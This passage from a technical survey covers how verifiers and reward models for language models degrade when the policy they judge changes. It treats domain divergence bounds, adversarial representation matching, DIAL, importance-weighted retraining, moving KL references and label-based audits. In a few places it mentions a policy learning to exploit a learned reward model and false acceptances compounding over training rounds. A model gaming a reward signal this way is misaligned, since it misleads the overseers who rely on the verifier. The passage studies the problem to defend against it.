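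The proxy distance works better for ranking source domains than for predicting target error. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target and four other product types as possible sources. Sources at a greater estimated distance from clothing gave higher target error. But for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above ½, so the bound was no use for predicting the error. A team with labelled outputs from several old policies could use the same method to choose which set to train a verifier on.

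### The term that needs new labels

The domain classifier uses no correctness labels, so it can't measure λ. For the class that distinguishes only "looks right" from "looks odd", if all kind C solutions were correct, the half-divergence would still be 0.28, but λ would fall from 0.40 to 0.18.

Source labels help estimate only one of the two errors that make up λ, because the other is the target error of h*. As Ben-David and colleagues say, a team with enough target labels to estimate that error accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored λ in their experiment on product reviews, where it was small. They had good reason to expect a small λ, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same thing for any product.

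The corresponding claim for a verifier would be that some verifier in the class catches both the old policy's mistakes and the new one's. This is plausible for a large pretrained model if the new policy differs from the old one only in style. It is less plausible if the new policy is much stronger, because Zhou and colleagues' verifiers missed errors much more often when the generator was strong.

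A team can use fresh labels to put an upper limit on λ, since λ is at most the sum of any verifier's source and target errors. The obvious verifier to use is the current one, but its target error is what the team wanted to know in the first place. It is usually better to use the labels to measure that error directly.

### Recognisable policies and failing verifiers

A domain classifier with near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence that the verifier is failing, because a difference in style can be enough to identify a policy. Suppose a new policy puts every final answer in a box and the old one never did. A classifier could then identify the policy without error, and if verifiers in the class can respond to boxes, the half-divergence is 1 and the bound is useless. But if the actual verifier gives the same verdict with or without a box, the boxes don't change its error.

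A verifier can also fail when a domain classifier does no better than chance. Suppose the source policy from the example stays the same, but a different target policy produces 32% A, 40% B, 20% C and 8% D. This target policy produces subtly wrong solutions in place of many of the source policy's routine correct ones. The share that looks right is 52% for both policies, so the two-category class can't distinguish them and the divergence is zero. But the rule that accepts everything that looks right has an error of 10% on the source and 28% on the target. The bound still holds because λ is 0.38.

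A classifier that read the full text could detect this change, since the total variation is 0.18. This is a reason to train two domain classifiers, one on the verifier's internal representation and one on the full text. If only the full-text classifier succeeds, either the difference is harmless or the verifier's representation has lost something that affects correctness. Reading a few of the outputs that the full-text classifier identifies most confidently would often show which explanation is right.

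### Scores and other losses

The HΔH-divergence is about accept-or-reject decisions. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to verifiers that give scores. For a loss function L that measures the difference between two scores, their *discrepancy distance* is

disc_L = max |E_S[L(h, h′)] − E_T[L(h, h′)]|

where the maximum again covers all pairs of verifiers in the class. If L is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, this is exactly half the HΔH-divergence. If L is the absolute difference between two scores, two verifiers that give 0.6 and 0.7 count as nearly agreeing.

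Let h_S* and h_T* be the best verifiers in the class for the source and target policies. Mansour and colleagues proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T*) + ε_S(h, h_S*) + disc_L + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*)

where each ε is now an average loss. For the "looks right" rule, which is the best in its class for the source policy and joint best for the target policy, this gives 0.30 + 0 + 0.28 + 0 = 0.58, compared with 0.78 from the earlier bound. The improvement comes from no longer counting the rule's source error twice. The two bounds are not directly comparable in general, and this one also contains a term that needs target labels, ε_T(h_T*).

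The bound's proof requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. The absolute difference qualifies, but the squared difference violates the triangle inequality, because the squared distance from 0 to 1 is 1, while the squared distances from 0 to ½ and from ½ to 1 add up to only ½. Log loss, which developers commonly use to train verifiers, isn't symmetric, but a team could still train with it and apply the bound to the absolute difference between scores and labels.

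Bounds based on *local* discrepancies also exist, but *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) points out that these discrepancies can't be estimated in standard domain adaptation, where the target data have no labels.

### Training a representation that hides the policy

So far the representation has been fixed. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues identified the choice of representation as a crucial factor in whether adaptation succeeds. If the source and target outputs have similar representations, the divergence is small. A verifier with low source error then has a small bound on its target error, provided λ is also small.

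Ajakan and colleagues turned this into a training method, the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN). A shared layer computes a representation of each input. One output layer predicts the label from this representation, and a second one predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. For a verifier, the two inputs at each training step would be a labelled old output and an unlabelled new one. The step adjusts the second output layer to distinguish them better, and adjusts the shared layer to make that harder while keeping the label prediction accurate. The shared layer and the label layer together minimise

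source label loss − μ · domain classifier's loss

where μ sets how strongly the method hides the domain. In experiments on product reviews, DANN predicted sentiment in the target domain better than an ordinary neural network or a support vector machine did.

The objective corresponds to the first two terms of the bound and does not control λ. Training can increase λ, because the verifier can't use information that the shared layer has discarded. Verifiers that see only part of a solution have the same risk.

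### How matching can go wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an example in which perfectly matching the representations of two domains ruins a classifier that made no errors on either. To apply the example to a verifier, suppose each output is a number. The old policy's outputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are correct above −½. The new policy's outputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are correct below 3/2. A verifier that accepts only the outputs between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either policy.

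A representation that adds 1 to the old outputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the correct old outputs now occupy the upper half and the correct new ones the lower half. Any verdict at a given point is therefore right for one policy and wrong for the other, so a verifier's source and target errors add up to 100%. Minimising the source error drives the target error to 100%. Matching reduces the divergence to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1.

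Half of the outputs are correct under both policies in this example. When the share of correct outputs differs, some error is unavoidable under a perfect match, however well the representation aligns the two policies. This follows from a short argument. If the representations match exactly, the verifier accepts the same share of both policies' outputs. Its error under each policy is at least the difference between the share it accepts and the share that is correct. If p_S and p_T are the shares of correct outputs, then

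ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_T − p_S|

In the four-kinds example, the share of correct solutions rises from 58% to 70%, so the two errors add up to at least 12%. A verifier that is perfect on the old policy accepts 58% of its outputs. With matched representations, it must also accept 58% of the new policy's outputs, so it wrongly rejects at least 12% of them. If the policy had become worse, with 40% of its solutions correct, the same verifier would wrongly accept at least 18% of its outputs. Matching therefore tends to produce false rejections when a policy improves and false acceptances when it gets worse.

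An incomplete match weakens the constraint. If a total variation of v remains between the representations, the minimum joint error falls to |p_T − p_S| − v, which reaches zero in the example when v is 0.12.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general form of this result using the Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. For any verifier that works from a shared representation,

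ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations))²

whenever the label distance is the larger of the two. The bound is weak for moderate changes. With a perfect match and shares of 58% and 70%, it gives a joint error of at least 0.6%, far below the 12% from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

The minimum error also says little about what will actually happen. Consider again a verifier that is perfect on the old policy, with a perfect match between the representations. The old policy produced 40% B and the new one produces only 10%, so the match must place another 30% of the new outputs among the old plain mistakes. The target error depends on which ones:

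- In the best case, these are 18 points of subtle mistakes and 12 points of correct solutions. The verifier rejects them all, and its target error is 12%, which is better than the original verifier's 16.4%.
- If the subtle mistakes stay among the routine correct solutions that they resemble, all 30 points must come from correct solutions. The verifier then rejects those wrongly and accepts 18 points of subtle mistakes, for a target error of 48%.
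- In the worst case, the match places as many outputs as possible with old outputs of the opposite label, and the target error is 72%.

The divergence and the source error are zero in all three cases, so the training objective has the same value in each. The middle case seems dangerous for verifiers because subtle mistakes are, by definition, close to correct solutions.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend matching the label distributions. A team could estimate the new policy's share of correct solutions from a few fresh labels, then weight the old correct solutions by 0.70/0.58 = 1.21 and the old incorrect ones by 0.30/0.42 = 0.71. This removes the forced error of 12%, but the target error could still be anywhere from 0 to 60%, depending on which outputs the matching groups together.

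They also give an upper bound that shows the cause of the trouble by replacing λ with the average difference between the two policies' labelling rules, taken under whichever policy makes it smaller. If the verifier sees the full text, this term is zero under covariate shift. If it sees only "looks right" or "looks odd", the probability that a solution is correct changes between the policies, from 96% to 75% for solutions that look right and from 17% to 50% for those that look odd. The term is then 0.24, and the bound for the "looks right" rule is 0.62.

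Zhao and colleagues tested whether matching causes harm in practice by training DANN to transfer between three datasets of digit images. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose within the first 10 iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The datasets contain the digits in different proportions, so the decline is consistent with the theory, although other effects of long adversarial training could contribute. Ajakan and colleagues used the error on held-out source data to decide when to stop training, and a team following that rule could train well past the peak in target accuracy without noticing.

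### DIAL, a domain-invariant reward model

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, applied the idea to reward models. Their method, DIAL, adds two output heads to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The reward head learns from labelled pairs of responses in the source domain, using the Bradley–Terry loss

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one and σ turns the difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability that y⁺ wins. The other head, called the critic, gives each embedding a score and learns to make the average score for source responses as much higher as possible than the average for target responses. A penalty on the critic's gradients stops it from achieving this with arbitrarily steep scores. The difference in averages then estimates the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average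 distance one would have to move the source embeddings to turn their distribution into the target's. The language model learns to reduce this distance. Unlike the KL divergence, the distance stays finite and informative when the two sets of embeddings don't overlap.

The theorem that accompanies the method has no term like λ. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance, the theorem bounds the target error by the source error plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance. But the proof assumes that each pair of responses is already ordered by the true reward, and for target pairs that ordering is the missing label. Suppose the better response in each source pair has embedding 1 and the worse has embedding 0, and these are reversed in the target domain. The unordered embeddings have the same distribution in both domains, so the distance is zero. Yet a reward of 4 times the embedding has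 an error of 1.8% on the source and 98.2% on the target, by the paper's measure. The theorem therefore needs the same kind of assumption that λ expresses when it is applied to embeddings that training has aligned.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL in four settings. The last column of the table is for a reward model trained on labelled target data, which DIAL does not use.

| Source → target | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
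|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts → Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | Accuracy | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Posts rewritten in formal English → original posts | Accuracy | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 10 labelled safety examples → full dataset | Accuracy | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student arguments → full essays | Rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did best on translation, where it matched training on target labels. Each source response in that test has natural counterparts in the target, so aligning the two domains is likely to match good responses with good ones. DIAL did worst on essays, where it closed only about 14% of the gap to target labels and one of the simpler baselines had a slightly higher rank correlation (0.562). Of the four tests, the essay test is the most similar to having a verifier judge harder work than it was trained on. The test with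 10 examples involves no shift, since both sets come from the same distribution.

In a further test, the reward model had to pick the odd one out from five foods. A model trained only on lists of fruit with one intruder can learn "not a fruit" instead of "different from the rest". DIAL raised accuracy on the target category from 31.8% to 55.9%, averaged over 20 combinations of food categories. Random guessing would score 20%. Wu and Choudhury point out that the method can also fail on this task. If the source task is to find the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find the fruit among vegetables, training could align fruits with vegetables and keep the rule "not a fruit". The same kind of reversal occurs in Zhao and colleagues' example. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data to address this.

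These tests mostly avoid the problem of changing success rates. The translation, rewriting and safety tests use pairs of one preferred and one rejected response, so half of the responses in each domain are preferred and the lower bound from label shares is zero. A verifier that accepts or rejects single solutions still faces this problem, because the share of correct solutions changes whenever the policy gets better or worse.

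Wu and Choudhury's experiment with policy training comes closer. They trained a small Gemma model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 227 prompts that were harmful or only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was whether the model complied or refused as it should, according to a larger model that classified the responses. After each of 20 epochs, they sampled one response per prompt from the current policy and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to these unlabelled responses. Over three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model.

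The share of acceptable responses must have risen as this policy improved, so matching evidently doesn't have to fail when the share changes. One possible reason is that the domain loss, with a weight of only 0.01, left the embeddings far enough apart that the lower bound didn't apply. The adapted reward model also received extra training after every epoch and the fixed one received none, so part of the gain could come from the extra training rather than the matching. And the results are for the policy's true reward, which is only indirect evidence about the reward model's accuracy on each new set of responses.

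A more direct test for verifiers would use correctness labels and a series of policies whose success rates rise, for example, from 40% to 70%. It would compare three verifiers on each policy: the original, one with the same extra training on old labels, and one with the domain loss added. It should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because matching a stronger policy is expected to increase false rejections and total accuracy could hide that increase.

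## Retraining the verifier with importance weights

A team can also use density ratios to change the verifier. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the old labels. Weighted training multiplies each output's loss by its density ratio:

L_w(h) = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i, y_i) · ℓ(h(x_i, y_i), z_i)

Here h is a candidate verifier and ℓ is its loss on one labelled output. Under covariate shift, the expected value of L_w(h) is h's loss on the target policy. With enough labels and adequate coverage, weighted training therefore finds the best verifier in the class for the target policy, rather than for the old policy as ordinary training does.

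### When weighting changes the verifier

If some verifier in the class matches the true labelling rule everywhere, it is the best one for both policies, and ordinary training finds it without weights. As Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) recount in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Shimodaira showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal in this case. In large samples, weighting helps only when the class is misspecified, meaning that every verifier in it is wrong somewhere. The weights then affect where the trained verifier makes its errors.

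The four-kinds example shows both cases if the target policy now produces more correct solutions by unusual methods:

| Kind of solution | Share, source policy | Share, target policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine and correct | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| B: plainly wrong | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| C: subtly wrong | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 |
| D: correct by an unusual method | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.875 |

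The verifiers considered earlier can only separate solutions that look right (A or C) from those that look odd (B or D). Among the old odd-looking solutions, wrong ones outnumber correct ones by 0.40 to 0.08, so ordinary training produces a verifier that rejects all odd-looking solutions. This verifier is wrong on C and D, so its target error is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35.

With weighting, the comparison for odd-looking solutions becomes 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05 wrong against 0.08 × 1.875 = 0.15 correct, so the verifier accepts them. It still accepts solutions that look right, so its target error is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

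As before, the ratios must come from the full text. If they came from "looks odd" alone, B and D would have the same ratio, and the wrong solutions would stay in the majority.

The team may not want this improvement. The weighted verifier accepts all of the new policy's solutions, while the ordinary verifier accepts 80% of them, and in both cases 25% of the accepted solutions are wrong. Weighting has removed false rejections but added false acceptances. A team that minds false acceptances more than false rejections should also build that into the loss. If a false acceptance costs over three times as much as a false rejection, the weighted loss favours rejecting everything.

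A verifier that can separate all four kinds gains nothing from weighting, because it learns to accept A and D and reject B and C with or without weights.

For other well-specified models, weighting can make the fit worse. Suppose the labeller flips 10% of labels at random, regardless of kind, and the model has only this rate left to learn. Every label is equally informative, so the unweighted average is the best estimate. With 1,000 labels, its standard error is 0.95 percentage points. The weighted average has a standard error of 1.65 points because its effective sample size is about 332.

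### Weighting with limited data

With few labels, a handful of heavily weighted outputs can determine the fit. Suppose the team has only 50 old labels. On average, one of them is a subtle mistake, with a weight of 10. If the sample contains three or more subtle mistakes, they often outweigh all the routine correct solutions, and the weighted verifier then rejects everything that looks right. This happens in about 5% of samples, and the target error is at least 0.65 when it does. There is also an 8% chance that the sample has too few unusual correct solutions to change how the verifier classifies odd-looking ones. Over all samples of 50 labels, the weighted verifier's target error averages about 0.28, which is still better than the ordinary verifier's 0.35, but the ordinary verifier almost never rejects everything that looks right.

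Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) analysed finite samples in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. For a class of |H| verifiers and a largest ratio W, with probability at least 1 − δ, every verifier's target error is at most its weighted error on the sample plus

√(2 · E_S[w²] · L / n) + 2 · W · L / (3n), where L = ln(|H| / δ)

The two-category class contains four rules. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.19, compared with 0.10 if the policy had not changed. The main term depends on the ratio's second moment, which is at most W, so the number of labels needed grows at most in proportion to W. In the bound that Ackermann and colleagues proved for reward models, it grows in proportion to W².

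### How ordinary training can concentrate its errors

Ordinary training can also do badly when the class contains a verifier that is nearly right everywhere. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) proved this in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Their models predict a number, such as the probability that a solution is correct, and the error is the squared difference from the true value. They assume some model in the class is within ξ of the truth on every input.

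Suppose a class has two verifiers. The even one is off by 0.1 on every output, so its squared error is 0.01 under any policy. The uneven one is exactly right on 15/16 of the old policy's outputs and off by 0.39 on the rest, so its squared error on the old policy is 0.39² / 16 = 0.0095. Ordinary training with enough data therefore picks the uneven verifier. If the new policy produces only outputs from that last 1/16, the largest density ratio is 16 and the uneven verifier's squared error rises to 0.152, while the even verifier's stays at 0.01.

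Even with unlimited data, ordinary training can produce a target error of almost W · ξ². Amortila and colleagues call this *misspecification amplification*.

Importance weights solve the problem in this example, since they count only the outputs that the new policy produces. But the team may not know the next policy when it trains the verifier. For that case, Amortila and colleagues propose *disagreement-based regression*, which chooses the h that minimises

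max over g of (1/n) · Σ 1[|h − g| ≥ τ] · ((h − z)² − (g − z)²)

The method compares each candidate h with every rival g, but only on outputs where their scores differ by at least τ. The theory requires τ to be at least 3ξ, which is 0.3 here. The two verifiers differ by only 0.1 on most outputs, so the comparison excludes these, even though the uneven verifier is exactly right on them. On the remaining sixteenth they differ by 0.49 and the uneven verifier does worse, so the method chooses the even one.

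The method's guaranteed target error is 17ξ² plus a term that shrinks as the number of labels grows. The density ratio still multiplies the second term, but it no longer multiplies the misspecification. In this example the guarantee is 0.17, which is worse than the 0.152 from ordinary training, so it only becomes useful for larger ratios. The method also does not appear to be computationally tractable, as Amortila and colleagues acknowledge, so for now it mainly shows that amplification is avoidable in principle.

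The assumption that some verifier in the class is nearly right everywhere is essential. If the best verifier is close to the truth only on average over the old policy's outputs, amplification can occur with any method that chooses a verifier from the class.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues applied weighted training to reward models for language models. Developers usually fit these reward models only once, on pairs from the initial policy. With unlimited pairs, the fit approaches the reward model in the class that is best for the initial policy. After the first policy update, a different model in the class is generally best for the current policy. The reward model in use is therefore an inconsistent estimate of the one that training needs, which makes the estimated direction of each later policy update inconsistent too. This argument depends on misspecification,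 because if the class contained the true reward, the same model would be best for every policy.

Their correction multiplies the loss on each pair by the ratio for both responses:

w(x, y⁺, y⁻) = [π_T(y⁺ | x) · π_T(y⁻ | x)] / [π_S(y⁺ | x) · π_S(y⁻ | x)]

If preferences have not changed, the probability that a rater prefers y⁺ cancels in the importance weight. By the bound, the weighted model approaches the best model for the current policy as the number of pairs grows. The unweighted model may remain worse no matter how many pairs are added.

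Retraining the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so the method works in rounds:

1. Train the reward model on the original pairs, weighted toward the current policy. In the first round all the weights are 1.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples with PPO, using a KL penalty that keeps it near the policy from the start of this round instead of the initial policy.
3. Reset PPO's value network, which predicts future reward, and the optimiser's stored state. Then start the next round.

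The method needs no new labels. On eight A100 processors, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

They first tested the idea on a problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model of only four hidden units, too small to fit the true reward everywhere. As the policy moved, the first reward model became inaccurate and ordinary PPO stagnated. Reward models retrained with unmodified importance weights were more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. Shimodaira's theory predicts this behaviour.

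In the language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters. This *gold* model labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses from each initial policy, always choosing the response it scored higher. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and the gold model then judged how often the final policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset. The table gives these win rates for summarising Reddit posts and answering short instructions.

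| Task and policy | Initial policy | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Instructions, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

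The gains are large for summaries and small for instructions. Extra policy training doesn't explain them, because two rounds used 200,000 samples, fewer than the 300,000 that PPO used on summaries. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 62.9% and 70.4%. The first row of the table averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points for the PPO and multi-round results, and the other rows use one seed each. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy used GRPO, a relative of PPO.

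The comparison also included a simpler weighting scheme, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO). It builds on DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. WPO weights each pair by the current policy's probabilities but not the old policy's, so it corrects the shift only if the old policy produced all responses equally often. WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three.

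### What produced the gain

The weights in the language-model experiments were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues modified them in two ways to reduce their variance. *Flattening*, which Shimodaira proposed, raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. *Relative weighting* replaces the source policy in the denominator with a mixture of source and target, which limits the ratio to 1/(1 − α):

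w = [P_T / (α · P_S + (1 − α) · P_T)]^η

Their settings were η = 0.001 and α = 0.9. If the new policy is e⁴⁰ times as likely as the old one to produce a pair, a log ratio of 40 nats, flattening alone reduces the pair's weight to e^0.04 = 1.04. Relative weighting first limits the ratio to 10, so the final weight is at most 10^0.001 = 1.002. A pair with a log ratio of −40 nats has a weight of 0.96.

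Such small differences would not affect the four-kinds example. The verdict on odd-looking solutions reverses only if D's weight is more than five times B's. The unmodified ratio is 15, so η must be at least 0.59.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that η = 0.001 approximates a geometric mean of the per-token ratios. Their instruction experiments used responses of 106 tokens, so a pair has 212 tokens and the geometric mean would need an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005. That exponent would give the 40-nat pair a weight of 1.21 without the relative adjustment.

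They also tried other exponents in two-round runs, without relative weighting:

| Exponent η | Weight of a pair at 40 nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.13 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 3.32 | 72.2% |

Every setting beat PPO, which scored 64.4% in the same comparison, but the win rate shows no trend as the weights become more unequal. The experiment lacks a control with η = 0, which would retrain the reward model with equal weights and leave everything else the same.

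An ablation with the Pythia 1B policy suggests that much of the gain comes from moving the KL reference. It used a single seed:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 points of the gain, which totals 9.0 points after two rounds and 12.1 after three. The paper doesn't state how long this run was, so it is unclear which total is the right comparison. The remaining gain is 1.1 points if it was two rounds and 4.2 if it was three, and a gain of 1.1 points could easily be chance.

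Even the larger figure might not be due to the importance weights. A new reward model trained on the same pairs could make slightly different mistakes, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model would lose some of its advantage. The full method also resets the value network, which could contribute to the result. The results are for the final policy, so they are only indirect evidence of the reward model's accuracy on that policy's outputs.

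The runs that retrained less often reached better final scores. This is another reason to doubt that outdated weights were the main problem, since retraining more often should then have helped. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the cause is the value network's inaccuracy after each reset, which could hide a benefit from fresher weights.

### Why moving the KL reference might help

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that does not involve the reward model's accuracy. They study training with a KL penalty of strength β. If each round finds the exact optimum and the next round uses it as the reference, then after t rounds

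π_t(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · e^(t · r(x, y) / β)

With a fixed reward, three exact rounds at β = 0.05 give the same policy as one exact round at β = 0.017. Moving the reference between rounds helps by making that policy easier to reach in training.

With a fixed reference, the penalty must be weak for the policy to improve much. Huang and colleagues proved that a basic policy-gradient method can then undergo *coverage collapse*, in which the probability of the best responses falls to almost zero while average reward is still rising. In their example, the initial policy produces an optimal response at least one time in six, yet training can take a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best reward. With a moving reference, the penalty can stay strong in every round, and simplified versions of PPO need only a polynomial number of steps.

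The KL experiments fit this account reasonably well. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening a fixed penalty improved PPO, but PPO still performed worse than their method. But they did not measure how often each policy produced the best responses, so they could not check for coverage collapse directly. The convergence proofs that cover both samples and training steps also assume policies that are linear in fixed features.

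Huang and colleagues take the reward as given, but a learned verifier makes mistakes that repeated rounds can amplify. In the earlier example, 1% of outputs are false acceptances that score 1, and everything else scores 0. With β = 0.5, one exact round raises the false acceptances to 6.9% of outputs. If the team then moves the reference and keeps the same verifier, false acceptances reach 36% after two rounds and 80% after three. The original reward model evidently remained good enough in the ablation, since the win rate rose. But a moving reference removes the limit on total drift, which gives a team more reason to keep checking the verifier.

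### Networks that fit all their training data

Weights can also lose their effect during training, even without flattening. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* when they trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, or *epochs*, they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights made the same prediction on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

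The cause is the shape of the usual loss. Let m be an example's *margin*, which is positive when the network classifies it correctly and grows with the network's confidence. For large m, the logistic loss is about e^(−m), so a weighted example contributes

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

Giving an example a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 256 ≈ 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all its margins, so a fixed reduction of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formalized this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For a linear classifier, training converges to the boundary with the largest minimum margin, which depends on the examples' positions, not their weights.

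This loss of effect can be harmful, because a network can fit every old label and still be wrong about new outputs, and the weights then no longer influence which mistakes it makes. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the networks fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

Several changes to training restore some of the effect of weighting. An *L2 penalty*, which discourages large network parameters, keeps the margins from growing without limit. But the strength of the weighting then depends on a setting unrelated to the density ratios, a drawback that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also notes. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not help. Removing examples from one class did change the networks' predictions, so a team with plenty of old data could keep each output with probability proportional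 to its ratio instead of weighting the loss.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues changed the loss instead. Theirs falls as 1/m^α for large margins, where α is now a positive constant, so a weighted example contributes

w / m^α = 1 / (m / w^(1/α))^α

The weight now divides the margin by a constant factor, and its effect doesn't fade as the margins grow. On image datasets with uneven classes or subgroups, their reweighted loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than reweighted cross-entropy. They also proved that exaggerating the weights can help. In the setting they analysed, one class has τ times as many training examples as the other but the two are equally common in the test data, so the ordinary correction gives the smaller class a weight of τ. A weight of about τ³ brings the test error close to zero with enough data, while the largest-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth.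 Flattening does the opposite, using an exponent below 1, so the best exponent depends on the model and its training as well as on the variance of the ratios.

A verifier trained only briefly may avoid the problem. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4 epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Weights would therefore still matter in a short fine-tuning run that leaves some training examples misclassified. A large verifier can memorise a small set of labels much sooner, so training accuracy is a better guide than the number of epochs to whether the weights still matter.

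### When to weight, flatten or collect labels

A simple way to test whether weighting makes any difference is to train one verifier with weights and one without, then count how often their verdicts differ on the new policy's outputs. If they differ no more often than two unweighted verifiers trained with different random seeds, the weights have had no detectable effect. Either the verifier already fits well where the new policy's outputs fall, the weights are too close to equal, or training has gone on too long.

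If the two verifiers' verdicts differ, a few fresh labels can show which verifier is better, because the team needs to label only solutions on which they disagree. In the example, they disagree on odd-looking solutions, three quarters of which are correct under the new policy. A random sample of 20 of these has a 98.6% chance of containing more correct solutions than wrong ones, which would favour the weighted verifier.

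Flattening the weights is worth trying when a few outputs carry most of the weight. In the example, an exponent of 0.75 raises the effective sample size from 332 to 533 per 1,000 labels, and the verifier still accepts odd-looking solutions. An exponent of 0.5 raises it to 743, but the verifier rejects those solutions again and its target error returns to 0.35. Effective sample size alone is a poor guide to choosing the exponent because it is highest when all the weights are equal, which corrects nothing. Training verifiers with several exponents and comparing them on fresh labels works better.

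For long solutions, there may be no useful exponent. After 10 nats of drift, the unmodified weights leave too few effective labels to train on, and an exponent small enough to fix this may make the weights almost equal. The team then needs labels on the new policy's outputs, as it does for any kind of solution missing from the old data. If it adds these labels to the old ones, it should compute the ratios against the combined source distribution, which limits their size and can make the weights usable without flattening.

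## Testing the verifier on labelled outputs of the new policy

The direct way to estimate a verifier's error on a new policy is to label a sample of that policy's outputs and compare the labels with the verifier's verdicts. This doesn't require density ratios, overlap between the two policies or any assumption about λ. If the sample is random and the labels are correct, the estimate is as reliable after 10 nats of drift as with no drift.

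In the four-kinds example, the tightest bound on the target error was 35.4%. Labelling a random sample of 200 outputs would give an error estimate of about 16%, give or take 5 points.

### How many labels a test needs

If the verifier makes no errors on n randomly chosen outputs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. With 300 labels the limit is 1.0%. Three errors among the 300 would raise it to 2.6%.

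Mohsin and colleagues apply the same formula to the tests that their coding model writes. If a test detects all of 32 deliberately broken versions of a patch, it could still miss up to 8.9% of such versions. With 64 versions, the limit is 4.6%. The limit holds only for new versions drawn from the same distribution as the ones tested. Similarly, an audit of a verifier covers only the policy that wrote the audited outputs, not later ones.

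When the verifier does make errors, the number of labels needed to measure a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / m²

In the example, 15.6% of the accepted solutions are wrong. Measuring a share of about 15% to within 3 points takes about 544 accepted outputs, and halving the margin takes four times as many. The verifier accepts 78% of the new policy's outputs, so the team has to generate about 700 solutions to get 544 accepted ones, but it doesn't have to label the rejected ones.

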